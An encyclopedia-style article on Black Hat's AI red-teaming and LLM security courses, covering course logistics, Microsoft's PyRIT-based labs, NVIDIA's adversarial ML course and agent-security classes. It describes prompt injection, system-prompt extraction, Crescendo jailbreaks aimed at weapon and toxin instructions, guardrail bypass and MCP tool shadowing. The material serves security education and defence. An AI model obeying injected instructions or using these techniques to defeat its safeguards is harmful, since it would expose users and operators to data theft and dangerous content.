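# Black Hat training courses on AI red teaming and LLM security

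## How Black Hat training works and when AI courses joined it

Black Hat is a series of commercial conferences on computer security. It began in 1997, and its best-known event, Black Hat USA, is held at the Mandalay Bay convention centre in Las Vegas for most of a week each August. Black Hat (2026) put the event's 2025 attendance at 20,000. Black Hat's *Upcoming Events* page also lists 2026 editions in Toronto, Bengaluru, Riyadh and London, the last on 7–10 December. Informa PLC, a London company, owns the series and runs it under the name Informa Festivals.

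Security professionals go to Black Hat mainly for Briefings and Trainings, which they pay for separately. Briefings are talks, usually 30 or 40 minutes long, in which researchers present new findings. Black Hat records them and publishes the slides. Trainings are multi-day courses in which students work through exercises on their own laptops, and nobody may record them. According to Black Hat's *Pass Comparison* for 2025, a Trainings pass covered the keynotes and the exhibition hall but no Briefings, and a Briefings pass included no courses. Since 2023 the Trainings have included a small group of courses on attacking and securing AI systems, with instructors from the AI red teams of NVIDIA and Microsoft and from independent training firms.

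### From proposal to certificate

Trainers submit written course proposals in response to Black Hat's Call For Trainings. A Training Review Board judges each one on its uniqueness, expertise and accuracy, according to an introduction for newcomers (Black Hat, 2024). Black Hat's *Trainer Keys to Success* advises applicants that board members spend most of their time on the syllabus, which must show how the trainer plans to teach the techniques it lists. The board treats an abstract longer than the syllabus as a red flag and gives extra scrutiny to any course with "advanced" in its title. Even an advanced course should include an easier exercise for students who are struggling. On an undated submission form, Black Hat also asked for three references from earlier teaching, the smallest and largest workable class sizes, the equipment students must bring, and the trainer's desired rate of pay.

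The trainers are outside contractors. Some run small training companies, some work for consultancies, and some have day jobs on a large company's security team. Orange Cyberdefense, which has taught at Black Hat for over two decades, advertises that its instructors are active penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. The board mostly judges a written plan, while students rate the teaching on an evaluation form at the end of the class. Black Hat invites returning trainers to show how they have dealt with earlier complaints.

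Most courses run for two or four days. At Las Vegas in 2025, the first day ran from 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. and the others from 9 to 6, with 75 minutes for lunch. Many two-day courses ran twice, on Saturday and Sunday and again on Monday and Tuesday, before the Briefings opened on Wednesday. Black Hat describes the formats to trainers as 16 and 32 hours, but without lunch and coffee breaks, a two-day class has a little under 15 hours of teaching. That is little time for a subject that is new to many students, which explains some of the preparation rules. Students bring their own laptop, cables and adapters. If a course needs software or accounts, the trainer must email instructions beforehand so that downloads don't take up class time. Students can switch courses once, before 2 p.m. on the first day, if another course has a free seat.

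Black Hat also sells courses online and outside its main conferences. Its *Registration* page for spring 2025, for example, listed four days of Trainings in Washington, D.C., which people could attend in person or over Zoom.

Black Hat has no standard price for a live course. Its *Registration* page for Las Vegas in 2025 listed a Briefings pass at $2,699 for early buyers and $2,899 at the regular rate, while each course's fee appeared on that course's own page. *Your Complete Guide to Black Hat USA 2026, Las Vegas*, which Stephenson (2026) wrote for the password-manager company LastPass, describes the same arrangement for 2026, with the Briefings costing $2,799 alone or $2,500 on top of the price of a course. Fees at DEF CON, the hacker convention that follows Black Hat in Las Vegas, give a rough idea of what a course costs. DEF CON charged $3,000 for *AI Agent Security Masterclass*, a two-day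 course in August 2026 with Abhay Bhargav and Vishnu Prasad. Bhargav had taught a two-day course of nearly the same name at Black Hat the week before. Another two-day DEF CON class, *AI SecureOps*, cost $2,000. DEF CON sets its own fees, so these figures suggest only that a Black Hat course costs roughly a few thousand dollars, before flights and hotel.

Black Hat's *Registration Terms & Conditions* for spring 2025 list low enrolment as the first reason it may cancel a class. Students in a cancelled class can take a full refund or move to another course, paying or getting back the difference in price. Under the summer 2025 terms, students who withdrew were charged $300 until 11 July and the entire fee after that. Black Hat tells trainers that most cancellations come near the early-registration deadline, which in 2025 fell ten weeks before the first class, and urges them to advertise on social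 media as soon as they hear that their course has been accepted. A course on a new subject therefore needs the board's approval and then enough paying students months before it starts.

Everyone who completes a course in person receives a digital certificate. Black Hat's *Certifications* page for 2025 requires physical presence and mentions no test, so the certificate shows only that the student attended. The online Trainings pass that year came with no certificate. Students who hold a qualification from ISC2, a professional body for security specialists, also earn continuing-education credits based on course hours, with 16 for two days and 32 for four.

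Stephenson reports that in 2026 students could also pay extra for a one- to two-hour on-site exam with practical problems, some in the "capture the flag" format, in which candidates prove that an attack worked by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Some trainers award their own credentials. In its *BlackHat USA 2026* listing for a one-day course, Certified AI Security Champion, AppSecEngineer promises certification through a capture-the-flag contest.

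### The basic concepts

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. This lets it answer questions, write code and operate other software. A company that builds a product on an LLM usually begins with a system prompt (also called a metaprompt), a set of standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. For example, an airline might instruct its assistant to discuss only bookings and never reveal another passenger's details.

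The developer's instructions in the system prompt, the customer's question and any document the software adds all reach the model as text. Developers can label the parts, but no label reliably stops the model from following the wrong one. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by writing input that the model treats as an instruction and follows instead of the developer's. In the indirect form, the attacker never interacts with the model. They put the instruction in a web page, an email or a shared file, and it takes effect when the model reads that content for someone else.

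A jailbreak is input that gets a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with building a weapon. People often use the word for prompt injection too, but the target is different. The user typing a jailbreak usually wants the answer, while the user is usually the victim of an indirect prompt injection.

The damage an injection can do depends on what the model is connected to. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can answer from, say, a company's current price list. Anyone who can add a document to the collection may then influence the answers. An agent is an LLM that can use tools, for example to read mail, query a database or run code. Many developers connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP),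 a common standard. An injected instruction can lead an agent to take a harmful action, and Virtualization Review's *Hands-On Lab* (2026) gives the example of an agent reaching a network service that nobody meant it to use. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a Briefing by two members of NVIDIA's AI Red Team, concludes that developers should assume an attacker may control the LLM and choose the agent's tools accordingly.

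Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on trained models of any kind, predates all of this. Its standard cases are evasion, poisoning, and extraction. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that the model misjudges it, for example by changing malware so that a detector passes it as harmless. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. In extraction, the attacker copies a model by querying it many times. Several Black Hat courses teach this material alongside LLMs.

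AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, or provoking it into harmful behaviour, so that its owner can fix the problems found. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In ordinary security work, a red team looks for ways to break in, but an AI red team may also report harmful behaviour that involves no attack, such as a chatbot giving a user dangerous medical advice.

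Two public references help testers decide what to look for. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the main security risks in LLM products, including prompt injection. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for a similar list about websites. MITRE ATLAS, from an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Microsoft's instructors drew on both, according to the certificate page for Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice*.

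### Counting the AI courses

Black Hat prints a map of the training rooms for each Las Vegas conference, with a list of the classes in them. These lists make it possible to count AI courses year by year. Each title counts once, even if the class ran twice in the week. A course belongs in the "attack or secure" column if it teaches students to attack or protect AI, and in the "use" column if students apply AI to some other security job, such as analysing malware.

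| Las Vegas | Courses on the map | Attack or secure AI | Both | Use AI for security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 88 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 87 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The only entry for 2023 on the list from Black Hat is NVIDIA's "Blackhat Machine Learning". The title doesn't make clear whether students would attack models or only use them, but the course counts as an attack course because members of NVIDIA's AI red team taught it. The 2023 total excludes one row, which was an exam.

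In 2024 NVIDIA returned, and Black Hat listed three more courses: Microsoft's "AI Red Teaming in Practice", a course by Dmitrijs Trizna and Luca Demetrio on attacking and defending the classifiers that detect malware, and a four-day introduction to machine learning and its vulnerabilities from AiB Security. The table leaves out one borderline case, a course on deception through synthetic media, because it appears to be about the people fooled by fake media.

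The 2025 total of four includes some new courses. Microsoft's two instructors returned with a new title, "Breaking GenAI", and the four-day introduction seems to have returned under a revised name. NVIDIA, Trizna and Demetrio were no longer on the list Black Hat printed. The new courses were one from RemoteThreat on attacking the platforms that companies use to build and host models, and one from Cignal LLC that taught AI security and safety through historic technological disasters. The entry under "both" is the AI Cyber Bootcamp from the training firm GTK Cyber. Givre's *What to Expect from GTK Cyber at Black Hat USA 2026* describes a later edition that devoted one of its four days to attacks on AI and most of the rest to building and using it.

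Courses on attacking AI appeared mainly in 2024, while almost all the growth in 2025 was in courses on using AI. Both groups were small, and even in 2025 only about one course in twenty covered attacks on AI or defences against them.

The lists probably miss some courses. Black Hat (2025) announced over 100 in-person and virtual Trainings for that summer, but the map shows 87. The map lists rooms, so it probably leaves out virtual courses. Any course that Black Hat cut in the spring for poor sales is presumably missing too. The table is therefore closer to a count of the courses students could attend in Las Vegas than of all the courses the board accepted.

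The proportion seems to have been rising by the end of 2025. Black Hat listed 16 courses for its smaller European conference in London that December, and three were about attacking or securing AI. All three had LLMs or agents in the title, while none of the Las Vegas courses on attacking or securing AI had mentioned either in theirs. One of the three, Gary Lopez's "AI Red Teaming: Attacks on LLMs, Agents, and Multimodal Systems", was also among the highlights that Black Hat (2026) announced for Singapore in April.

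Black Hat again announced over 100 Trainings for Las Vegas in August 2026. Stephenson's selection from the schedule includes Lopez's course, the AI Agent Security Masterclass, "Adversarial AI: Red Teaming the Entire AI Supply Chain" and a one-day class called "Applied AI Auditing & Defense". AppSecEngineer's *BlackHat USA 2026* page confirms the masterclass, with Bhargav as trainer. The firm also offered the one-day Certified AI Security Champion. GTK Cyber brought back its bootcamp and added a day on AI for executives. The one-day format is a change, since every class on the 2025 map lasted two or four days. Stephenson also names AI-300, an advanced AI red teaming course from the certification company OffSec. That entry is less certain, because Applied Technology Academy, which teaches OffSec's courses at Black Hat, advertised two others for Las Vegas that summer and did not mention AI-300.

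## What Microsoft's AI Red Team course teaches

Microsoft's AI Red Team began in 2018, looking mainly for ordinary security holes and evasion attacks on older kinds of machine learning model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team also trained Microsoft's other red teams and adapted that training into a course, "AI Red Teaming in Practice", according to NDC Conferences, which offered a version to software developers. Amanda Minnich and Gary Lopez first taught the course at Black Hat in Las Vegas in August 2024.

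### From Microsoft to Tinycode

Microsoft (2024) advertised the first run as a single entry from Saturday 3 August to Tuesday 6 August, with Martin Pouliot as a third instructor. Black Hat's certificates covered 3–4 August and 16 credit hours, so the class lasted two days and the instructors presumably taught it twice. NVIDIA taught its own two-day class on adversarial machine learning at the same conference. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)* (2024) was a remote run of Microsoft's course on 18 and 19 November. In April 2025 Minnich and Lopez took the course to Singapore, where Black Hat listed it as class 2108. Later that year they returned to Las Vegas with the course retitled "Breaking GenAI: Offensive Security for Modern AI Systems", which Black Hat scheduled for 2–3 August and again for 4–5 August.

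Microsoft itself seems to have stopped teaching courses at Black Hat. Microsoft (2026) listed a keynote, three Briefings and other sessions for Las Vegas in August 2026, but no course, whereas its 2024 list opened with one. This isn't proof, because a marketing page can leave things out. Black Hat's list for Singapore in April 2026 has no Microsoft class either. It has a two-day course called "AI Red Teaming: Attacks on LLMs, Agents, and Multimodal Systems", from a company listed by Black Hat as Tiny Code, Inc.

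This is almost certainly Lopez's company. RSA Conference's *Gary Lopez*, a speaker biography for a talk in March 2026, describes him as the founder of Tinycode, a start-up that helps organisations secure their AI systems, and says he spent four years at Microsoft. Black Hat had already sold the same course under his name in London in December 2025, and Stephenson's selection for Las Vegas in 2026 includes it. So Lopez taught a course derived from the Microsoft one in 2026, for his own company. Black Hat describes it in one sentence, as systematic techniques for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in LLMs, agents and multimodal applications (those that handle images or sound as well as text). It is unclear how many of the Microsoft exercises Lopez kept.

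Both instructors came to AI from conventional security. Minnich has a doctorate in computer science and used machine learning to classify malware at Sandia National Laboratories and the security firm Mandiant, according to Informa Connect's *Offensive Security for GenAI Models and Agent Systems*. At Twitter, Minnich looked for foreign interference in elections. At Microsoft, Minnich became a principal research manager on the AI Red Team. Lopez worked on vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. At Microsoft, he created PyRIT, the team's toolkit for automating attacks, and studied whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Pouliot designed the class exercises with Minnich and Lopez and ran the servers and scoring.

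### The three pillars

Every description of the Black Hat course under its original name opens with the remark that red teaming AI involves much more than prompt injection. The instructors divide the subject into three "pillars": ordinary software flaws in AI products, flaws specific to AI, and Responsible AI (RAI) failures, Microsoft's term for harmful content and social harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe operations that fit each pillar.

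The testers found server-side request forgery, a type of flaw much older than LLMs, in an application that used generative AI to process video. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video files. When the testers uploaded a malicious file they had built, the service made network requests on their behalf while processing it. An attacker could have used this to reach internal machines that outsiders can't contact directly. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. A tester who only typed prompts into the application would probably have missed the flaw.

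The paper describes an attack that exploited an AI-specific flaw. The testers first used prompt injections in languages with little training text to identify a system's internal Python functions. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and running the script gave them private user data. The data theft was conventional, but gaining access depended on the model treating an outsider's text as instructions.

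Responsible AI (RAI) failures can occur without an attacker. In one operation, the team tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for people in everyday scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender. The testers sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They needed many pictures because a single male boss would not show bias, since the generator had to draw someone. Someone still had to decide what proportion of male bosses would be a problem.

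The pillars overlap, because two of them describe the cause of a failure and the RAI pillar describes the harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts images and found that it usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when similar requests were written on an image. The weakness was specific to AI, and the result was an RAI failure. In its own work, the team records the weakness and the impact of each finding separately, along with the system, the techniques and the person the tester is imitating, who may be an ordinary user who means no harm.

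### How the description changed

In the 2024 description, the instructors promised that students would be able to probe any machine learning system for the vulnerabilities in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. They also promised to use only open-source tools and frameworks, and Black Hat's page names five. Semantic Kernel and LangChain are toolkits for building applications on LLMs, NeMo Guardrails restricts what a chatbot will discuss, and Counterfit is an older Microsoft program for attacking machine learning models. The fifth, MITRE ATLAS, is a catalogue, not a tool. Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice (Online)* repeats this text word for word.

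By the Singapore run, the course description no longer included the list of tools or the OWASP Top 10. In Black Hat's *AI Red Teaming in Practice [2108]*, the instructors instead promised to teach students to find vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, "using both manual and automated methods". Students would also examine real flaws from Microsoft's products and services as examples of the "break-fix" cycle, in which a red team attacks a system, developers repair it and the red team attacks again.

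The study of real flaws is the more important addition because few people outside Microsoft can see how its red team found a flaw in a product and what the developers did about it, whereas anyone can download LangChain. It is unclear from the description how many cases the instructors showed or in how much detail.

PyRIT appears in neither Black Hat description. The longer description from NDC Conferences shows that PyRIT was the "automated" part of the course there, and that coding labs introduced students to it. Students needed a laptop, paid access to OpenAI's models, and an account at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. The same text mentions lectures on how models such as GPT and Stable Diffusion work, exercises against custom-built applications, and sessions on how to defend those applications. Some of this may have been in the 2024 class too, since a course's description can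 change when its content doesn't.

### The twelve lab challenges

In the practical part of the class, students attacked chatbots that the instructors had built for the purpose. Microsoft later published twelve of the challenges, and its *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* gives the goal and difficulty of each. Six are easy, four medium and two hard.

| Type of challenge | Labs | What the student must achieve |
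|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 1 (easy), 7 (medium) | The chatbot reveals the contents of a password file |
| System prompt extraction | 2 (easy), 8 (medium) | The chatbot reveals a secret word from its system prompt |
| Multi-turn attack | 3, 4, 5 (easy) | Over several messages, the chatbot produces content it should refuse |
| Multi-turn attack with guardrails | 9 (medium), 10 (hard) | The same, with added defences |
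| Indirect prompt injection | 6 (easy), 11 (medium), 12 (hard) | An instruction placed in a mock web page takes effect |

In each lab the student gets a chat window and a stated goal. The password labs and the secret-word labs look alike but teach different things. The password labs show that persuasion can be enough to overcome an instruction not to disclose a file, even though a developer may trust that instruction to protect it. In the easier secret-word lab, students use encoding and obfuscation, changing the form of a request or an answer so that the model no longer connects it with the rule against disclosure. Developers often put confidential details in system prompts, and a student who has extracted a prompt will probably be less inclined to do so.

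The multi-turn labs use Crescendo, a kind of jailbreak that Microsoft researchers described in 2024. The attacker opens with a harmless question on a related subject, then asks for a little more each time, building on the model's earlier answers so that each request seems like a natural continuation. A defence that checks each message separately can miss the direction of the conversation. In the three easy versions, students try to get instructions for a petrol bomb, instructions for producing botulinum toxin, and a profane rant about inflation. Microsoft turned the safety filters off for these, leaving little besides the model's own training to prevent it from complying.

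Labs 9 and 10 repeat the petrol bomb task with guardrails, which are checks outside the model, such as a filter that blocks messages or answers that look harmful. The student now has to get past both the model's own refusals and the guardrails, since a conversation that gradually gets the model to comply may still produce an answer that the filter blocks. Microsoft describes the medium and hard versions in the same words, so they presumably differ in how strict the guardrails are.

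For indirect injection, the student plays an outsider and edits a mock web page, adding text that has to work in a conversation they can't see.

In class, the challenges appeared on a contest platform with a leaderboard. Students submitted their conversations, and reviewers scored them and sent back comments. This review matters most for the multi-turn labs, where someone has to judge whether a vague, half-finished set of instructions counts as a success, whereas a secret word is either right or wrong. A separate program let students submit AI-generated pictures, so the class also included image exercises that are not among the twelve.

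### From trying by hand to PyRIT

Suppose a chatbot can read a password and has been instructed not to reveal it. A student working by hand asks for the password, gets a refusal, and tries again with a change, such as a different reason for asking or a different format for the answer. The student can also adjust to the kind of refusal, since a chatbot may deny having a password or admit having it but refuse to share it. After twenty minutes, the student may have the password, or may know only that about fifteen approaches failed once each.

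PyRIT can take over this trial and error. The student chooses a target, here the chatbot, and writes down the objective in plain language. A second LLM plays the attacker, and a scorer judges the results. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The attacking model writes a message intended to achieve the objective.
2. PyRIT sends the message to the target, if the student wishes after passing it through a converter that changes its form, for example into another encoding.
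3. The scorer checks the target's reply against the objective.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacking model receives the reply and writes a new message in light of it.

A loop like this also needs a stopping rule. It normally ends when the scorer reports success or the conversation reaches a maximum number of turns preset by the student. Without that limit, the loop would keep running against a target that resists every attack, and the bill for model access would keep growing. Reaching the limit shows only that this attacker failed within that many turns, not that the target is safe.

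Repetition matters because LLMs don't always give the same answer to the same message. If an attack works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, a student who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing it fail. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 87% for 100 attempts. The chatbot's owner should therefore worry about an attacker who can automate the attempts, even if no student got through by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues give this as one reason to test at scale, since many runs also let a team estimate how often a failure occurs.

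The scorer is the part most prone to error. A few lines of code can check whether the password appears in the reply, but they will miss one that the chatbot spells backwards. An LLM scorer might catch the reversed password, but it might also accept a password that the chatbot made up. Students who have first done the exercise by hand can more easily notice either mistake.

Microsoft has published PyRIT notebooks, which are files of runnable code with explanations, for one password lab and one Crescendo lab. With small changes, the notebooks also work for the other password and Crescendo labs. The secret-word and indirect-injection labs have no notebooks. Microsoft showed this automation at its Build conference in May 2025, nine months after the first class, so the earliest students may have done more by hand.

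### Where the course matches the team's field experience

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the team's operations, and several are recognisable in the course. But Minnich, Lopez and Pouliot co-wrote the paper, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence that the syllabus is right.

The closest match is the lesson that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, or better. Much academic research uses gradient-based attacks, in which a program uses a model's internal numbers to calculate how to alter an input. These attacks take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. The paper also cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that may have been designed to fool a machine learning phishing detector. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. In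 all twelve labs, the student has only a chat window or a web page, which is roughly what a real attacker would have.

The paper also supports teaching PyRIT. The team had too many products to test entirely by hand, and the toolkit let it move most of its work from manual probing to a mix of manual and automated testing. The team is just as firm that automation shouldn't replace people. It found LLM scorers good enough for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical or biological weapons, where it has had to ask specialists. In the botulinum lab, for example, a reviewer can see that the chatbot has stopped refusing, but without training in microbiology can't tell whether its instructions would work. The lab therefore tests whether a student can get past a refusal, but is a poor measure of how dangerous the answer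 is.

Other lessons are harder to fit into a lab. The team starts an operation by deciding which harms to look for, based on what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with fiction. A small model may not understand encoded text, in which case encoded attacks are a waste of time. In the labs, the instructors have already made these decisions and the student starts with a goal known to be achievable, whereas a tester on a real product may spend days looking for a weakness that isn't there.

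The published labs also cover the pillars unevenly. None involves a traditional software flaw like the one in the video application. In all the harmful-content labs, the student is trying to cause the failure, although Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it without trying. Their example is a chatbot talking to someone in distress, which the team tested by playing that person in long conversations. The lectures or the image exercises may have filled some of these gaps.

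Bullwinkel and colleagues' account of the break-fix cycle suggests a limit to any short course, though they don't discuss classroom exercises. They recommend several rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 family of small language models and reported a 75% reduction in harms. Instructors can explain such a case in a class with under 15 hours of teaching, but students who break a chatbot on the second afternoon won't be there to test it again after its developers have changed it. At Microsoft, the red team reports problems, and the product's developers are responsible for fixing them.

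## What NVIDIA and the independent trainers teach

NVIDIA's AI Red Team began teaching at Black Hat a year before Microsoft's did. Black Hat's *BHUS23 Training Map* lists two sessions of its two-day machine learning course in Las Vegas in August 2023, and Black Hat (2023) issued certificates for another in London that December. NVIDIA taught the course again in Las Vegas in August 2024, this time with Dreadnode. NVIDIA's students worked mostly on the models themselves, including some that don't involve language, whereas students in Microsoft's published labs attack finished chatbots by typing into them or editing a page the chatbot reads.

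### NVIDIA's machine learning course

NVIDIA said the first run had over 20 notebooks and 200 slides. At a minute per slide, a class with just under 15 hours of teaching would have had about 35 minutes for each notebook. NVIDIA conceded that "it was a lot", and students took the slides and notebooks home to continue. The 2023 course started with NumPy, a Python library for calculating with arrays of numbers, and progressed to algorithmic attacks on LLMs. Each module covered some theory and then applied it.

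Three modules covered the standard attacks on trained models: evasion (altering an input), extraction (copying the model) and poisoning (corrupting its training data). In the 2024 labs, for example, students altered pictures until an image classifier mislabelled them.

Two more modules in 2023 covered attacks that expose training data. In inversion, the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct sensitive data, such as a face from a face-recognition system. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's patient records, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

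Another module, on assessments, covered tools and standard methods for testing a model's security. The last module, on LLMs, included prompt injection in 2024 and showed that many of the earlier attacks also apply to language models, according to NVIDIA (2024). Membership inference no longer had its own module that year, but students still practised it in the labs.

Black Hat's *Blackhat Machine Learning* describes the course as accessible to data scientists and security practitioners. Heads of security also attended in 2024. In 2023, NVIDIA thought most students' organisations were only beginning to adopt and secure machine learning. Many students asked how likely attacks on machine learning were. NVIDIA's red team pointed out that defensive products had used machine learning for years and that attackers bypassed it every day, but its write-up gives no figures. Will Pearce, who co-wrote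 it, had earlier led the red team for Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy ML group, according to his NVIDIA staff biography, *Will Pearce*.

NVIDIA seems to have stopped teaching the course at Black Hat after 2024. The course is missing from Black Hat's course lists for Las Vegas in August 2025 and London in December 2025, though those lists may leave out online classes. By August 2024, NVIDIA was directing people to a self-paced version.

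### A worked example of evasion

The numbers in this example are an illustration and don't come from the course. Suppose a detector measures three features of a file, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and calculates a score:

score = 0.9*x*₁ − 0.4*x*₂ + 0.7*x*₃ − 1

The detector flags any file with a positive score, such as a malicious file with the features (1, 0, 1), which scores 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6.

The attacker wants to lower the score while changing each feature as little as possible. The attacker reduces the first and third features by 0.35 each because their weights are positive, and raises the second by 0.35 because its weight is negative. The new input, (0.65, 0.35, 0.65), scores 0.585 − 0.14 + 0.455 − 1 = −0.1, so the file passes.

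Moving every feature by an amount *ε* in this way lowers the score by *ε* times the sum of the weights' sizes, here 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2, so any step larger than 0.3 would have been enough. With more features, the steps can be much smaller. If a linear image detector used 10,000 pixels with weights averaging 0.01 in size, the sum would be 100, and a step just above 0.006 would cancel a score of 0.6. If black is 0 and white is 1, that step is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture, and a person would probably not notice it.

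A neural network has no single weight for each input feature, so the attacker calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each feature affects the score. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature one step in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can miss, and attackers often take many small ones.

The attacker in this example knows the weights. Without them, extraction can come first. If the detector reports its score, four queries are enough:

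| Input | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1 | The constant is −1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.1 | The first weight is 0.9 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1.4 | The second weight is −0.4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | −0.3 | The third weight is 0.7 |

The attacker can then plan the evasion on a copy, without sending the real detector anything suspicious. A detector that returns only "flagged" or "passed" reveals less per query. A large neural network has far too many parameters to recover this way, but an attacker may still train an approximate copy.

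Real files are also harder to alter than pictures. Whether a program contacts a server is a yes-or-no feature, so an attacker can't reduce it by 0.35, and removing the connection may break the malware. This is one reason not to assume the image labs taught students much about malware detectors. Microsoft's red team argues more broadly that real attackers usually lack the access that gradient attacks require and don't need them anyway. This objection is strongest for commercial chatbots and weaker for companies that run open models, since an attacker can download the same weights.

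### LLM applications and agents

NotSoSecure, a training firm within the IT company Claranet, takes almost the opposite approach to NVIDIA. Its two-day course, "Mastering LLM Integration Security", is about the software around a model. Black Hat's *BHEU25 Training Map* lists it in the London programme for December 2025. Claranet recommends it to security staff, developers, system architects and product managers with a basic grasp of LLMs and some security experience.

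Claranet's *Mastering LLM Integration Security* starts with how to write good prompts. Most of the other modules are named after risks in the 2023 OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and follow the same order. In the first attack lab, students have to persuade a model playing a maths professor that a wrong answer is right. The exercise is harmless, but it shows that what a model treats as correct can depend on what the user tells it.

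In the second lab, students plant an indirect injection in data that the application fetches for its model. In the Bank of NSS, a lab in the next module, an LLM agent answers customers' questions about their balances, and students use prompt injection to get information from other people's accounts. The agent's model repeatedly reasons about what to do, uses a tool and reads the result. If the balance tool accepts any account number the model supplies, anyone who can influence the model can choose the account. A developer could fix this by taking the number from the customer's login, which the model can't change.

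Claranet built the bank on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so students who break it quickly learn little about how well a current model would resist. But the design mistake would be the same with any model.

Three labs deal with insecure output handling, where software trusts what a model produces:

- An application summarises documents and displays the result in a web page. Students hide instructions in a document so that the summary contains code, which the page then displays.
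- An agent analyses computers on a network, and students try to make it run commands of their own.
- "Stock Bot" fetches market data from outside sources, and students try to make it fetch something from inside the company's network.

The Stock Bot lab has much the same result as the flaw Microsoft's testers found in a video application, except that the attacker achieves it by talking to a model. In later labs, students plant false facts in an LLM's training data, alter medical records through an agent that should only describe diagnoses, and look for undocumented functions in a file-management agent. They can use the labs for 30 days after the course. Claranet promises to teach defences throughout, but nearly all the labs it describes are attacks.

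AppSecEngineer's AI Agent Security Masterclass spends much more time on defence. Abhay Bhargav taught it at Black Hat on 1–2 August 2026, and AppSecEngineer listed five topics for that class, including agents that use MCP. DEF CON's outline is much longer, and covers the edition that Bhargav and Vishnu Prasad taught nine days later. The labs described here come from the DEF CON outline, though the Black Hat class was presumably similar.

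That edition was for people who work in application security. The trainers rated it advanced and recommended basic Python, but required no experience with machine learning. On the first day, students build a small agent, then a question-answering system that draws on a collection of security documents. They add a poisoned document to the collection, watch the effect and try to block it with a filter or a change to the prompt. In the afternoon, they model threats to an agent by listing what an attacker might want from it and where it accepts untrusted input. An LLM suggests threats they may have missed.

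On the second day, students attack an agent that the trainers have deliberately given too much power. It can read logs, send alerts and change a configuration file, all without confirmation. Students then repair the agent and repeat their attacks. This is a small version of the break-fix cycle, except that the same students do both the attacking and the repairing, and the trainers have chosen the flaws.

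Some of the suggested repairs are much stronger than others. Removing the tool that writes files works no matter how an attacker manipulates the model. A filter for known attack phrases may block the earlier attack but miss the same request in different words. A student who only repeats the old attack won't see the difference between these repairs. The outline does warn against relying on the prompt alone for critical rules, and it recommends human approval for actions such as deleting data.

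The session after lunch is about MCP. Students get an agent with a file tool, an email tool and a secretly malicious third-party "helper". The model receives the descriptions of all its tools together, so the helper can offer a function with the same name as the real email function. If the agent calls the wrong one, the email goes to the attacker. Bhargav and Prasad call this shadowing. Students find the diverted email in the logs, then remove the helper or isolate the tools from one another.

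They also compare a tool's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its code, with that of the genuine version. This would catch an update that made a safe tool harmful, but not a tool that was already malicious when the company first approved it. Parts of the lab were apparently unfinished when the trainers wrote the outline, since they describe one suggested defence as a hypothetical setting.

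AppSecEngineer taught a course on software supply chains in Las Vegas in 2025, and that course clearly influenced the MCP session. The trainers compare malicious tools to lookalike software packages, which attackers publish under names that developers might mistake for the real ones.

Bhargav also taught the one-day Certified AI Security Champion course on 4 August 2026. According to AppSecEngineer, students exploit the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs, secure agents and MCP, and set up guardrails and monitoring before the certification contest. The course fits the contest and most of the masterclass's subject into half the time, so students probably covered each topic fairly quickly. AppSecEngineer lists no prerequisites.

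### Platforms, supply chains and first principles

An attacker may be able to steal or corrupt a model by breaking into the systems that build and run it, without sending the model a prompt. RemoteThreat taught a two-day class on those systems, "Advanced Red Teaming against MLSecOps and AI-as-a-Service Platforms", twice in Las Vegas in 2025. Its exercises and prerequisites are unknown, but other work on the subject suggests likely targets.

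IBM's *Becoming the trainer*, a study of attacks on training environments, describes machine learning operations (MLOps) as the practice of deploying and maintaining models. MLSecOps adds security to that practice. Someone who controls a training environment can copy the finished model or change the data before training starts. The 2025 survey *Towards Secure MLOps* matches attacks to each phase of MLOps, starting with the attacker gathering information about the target.

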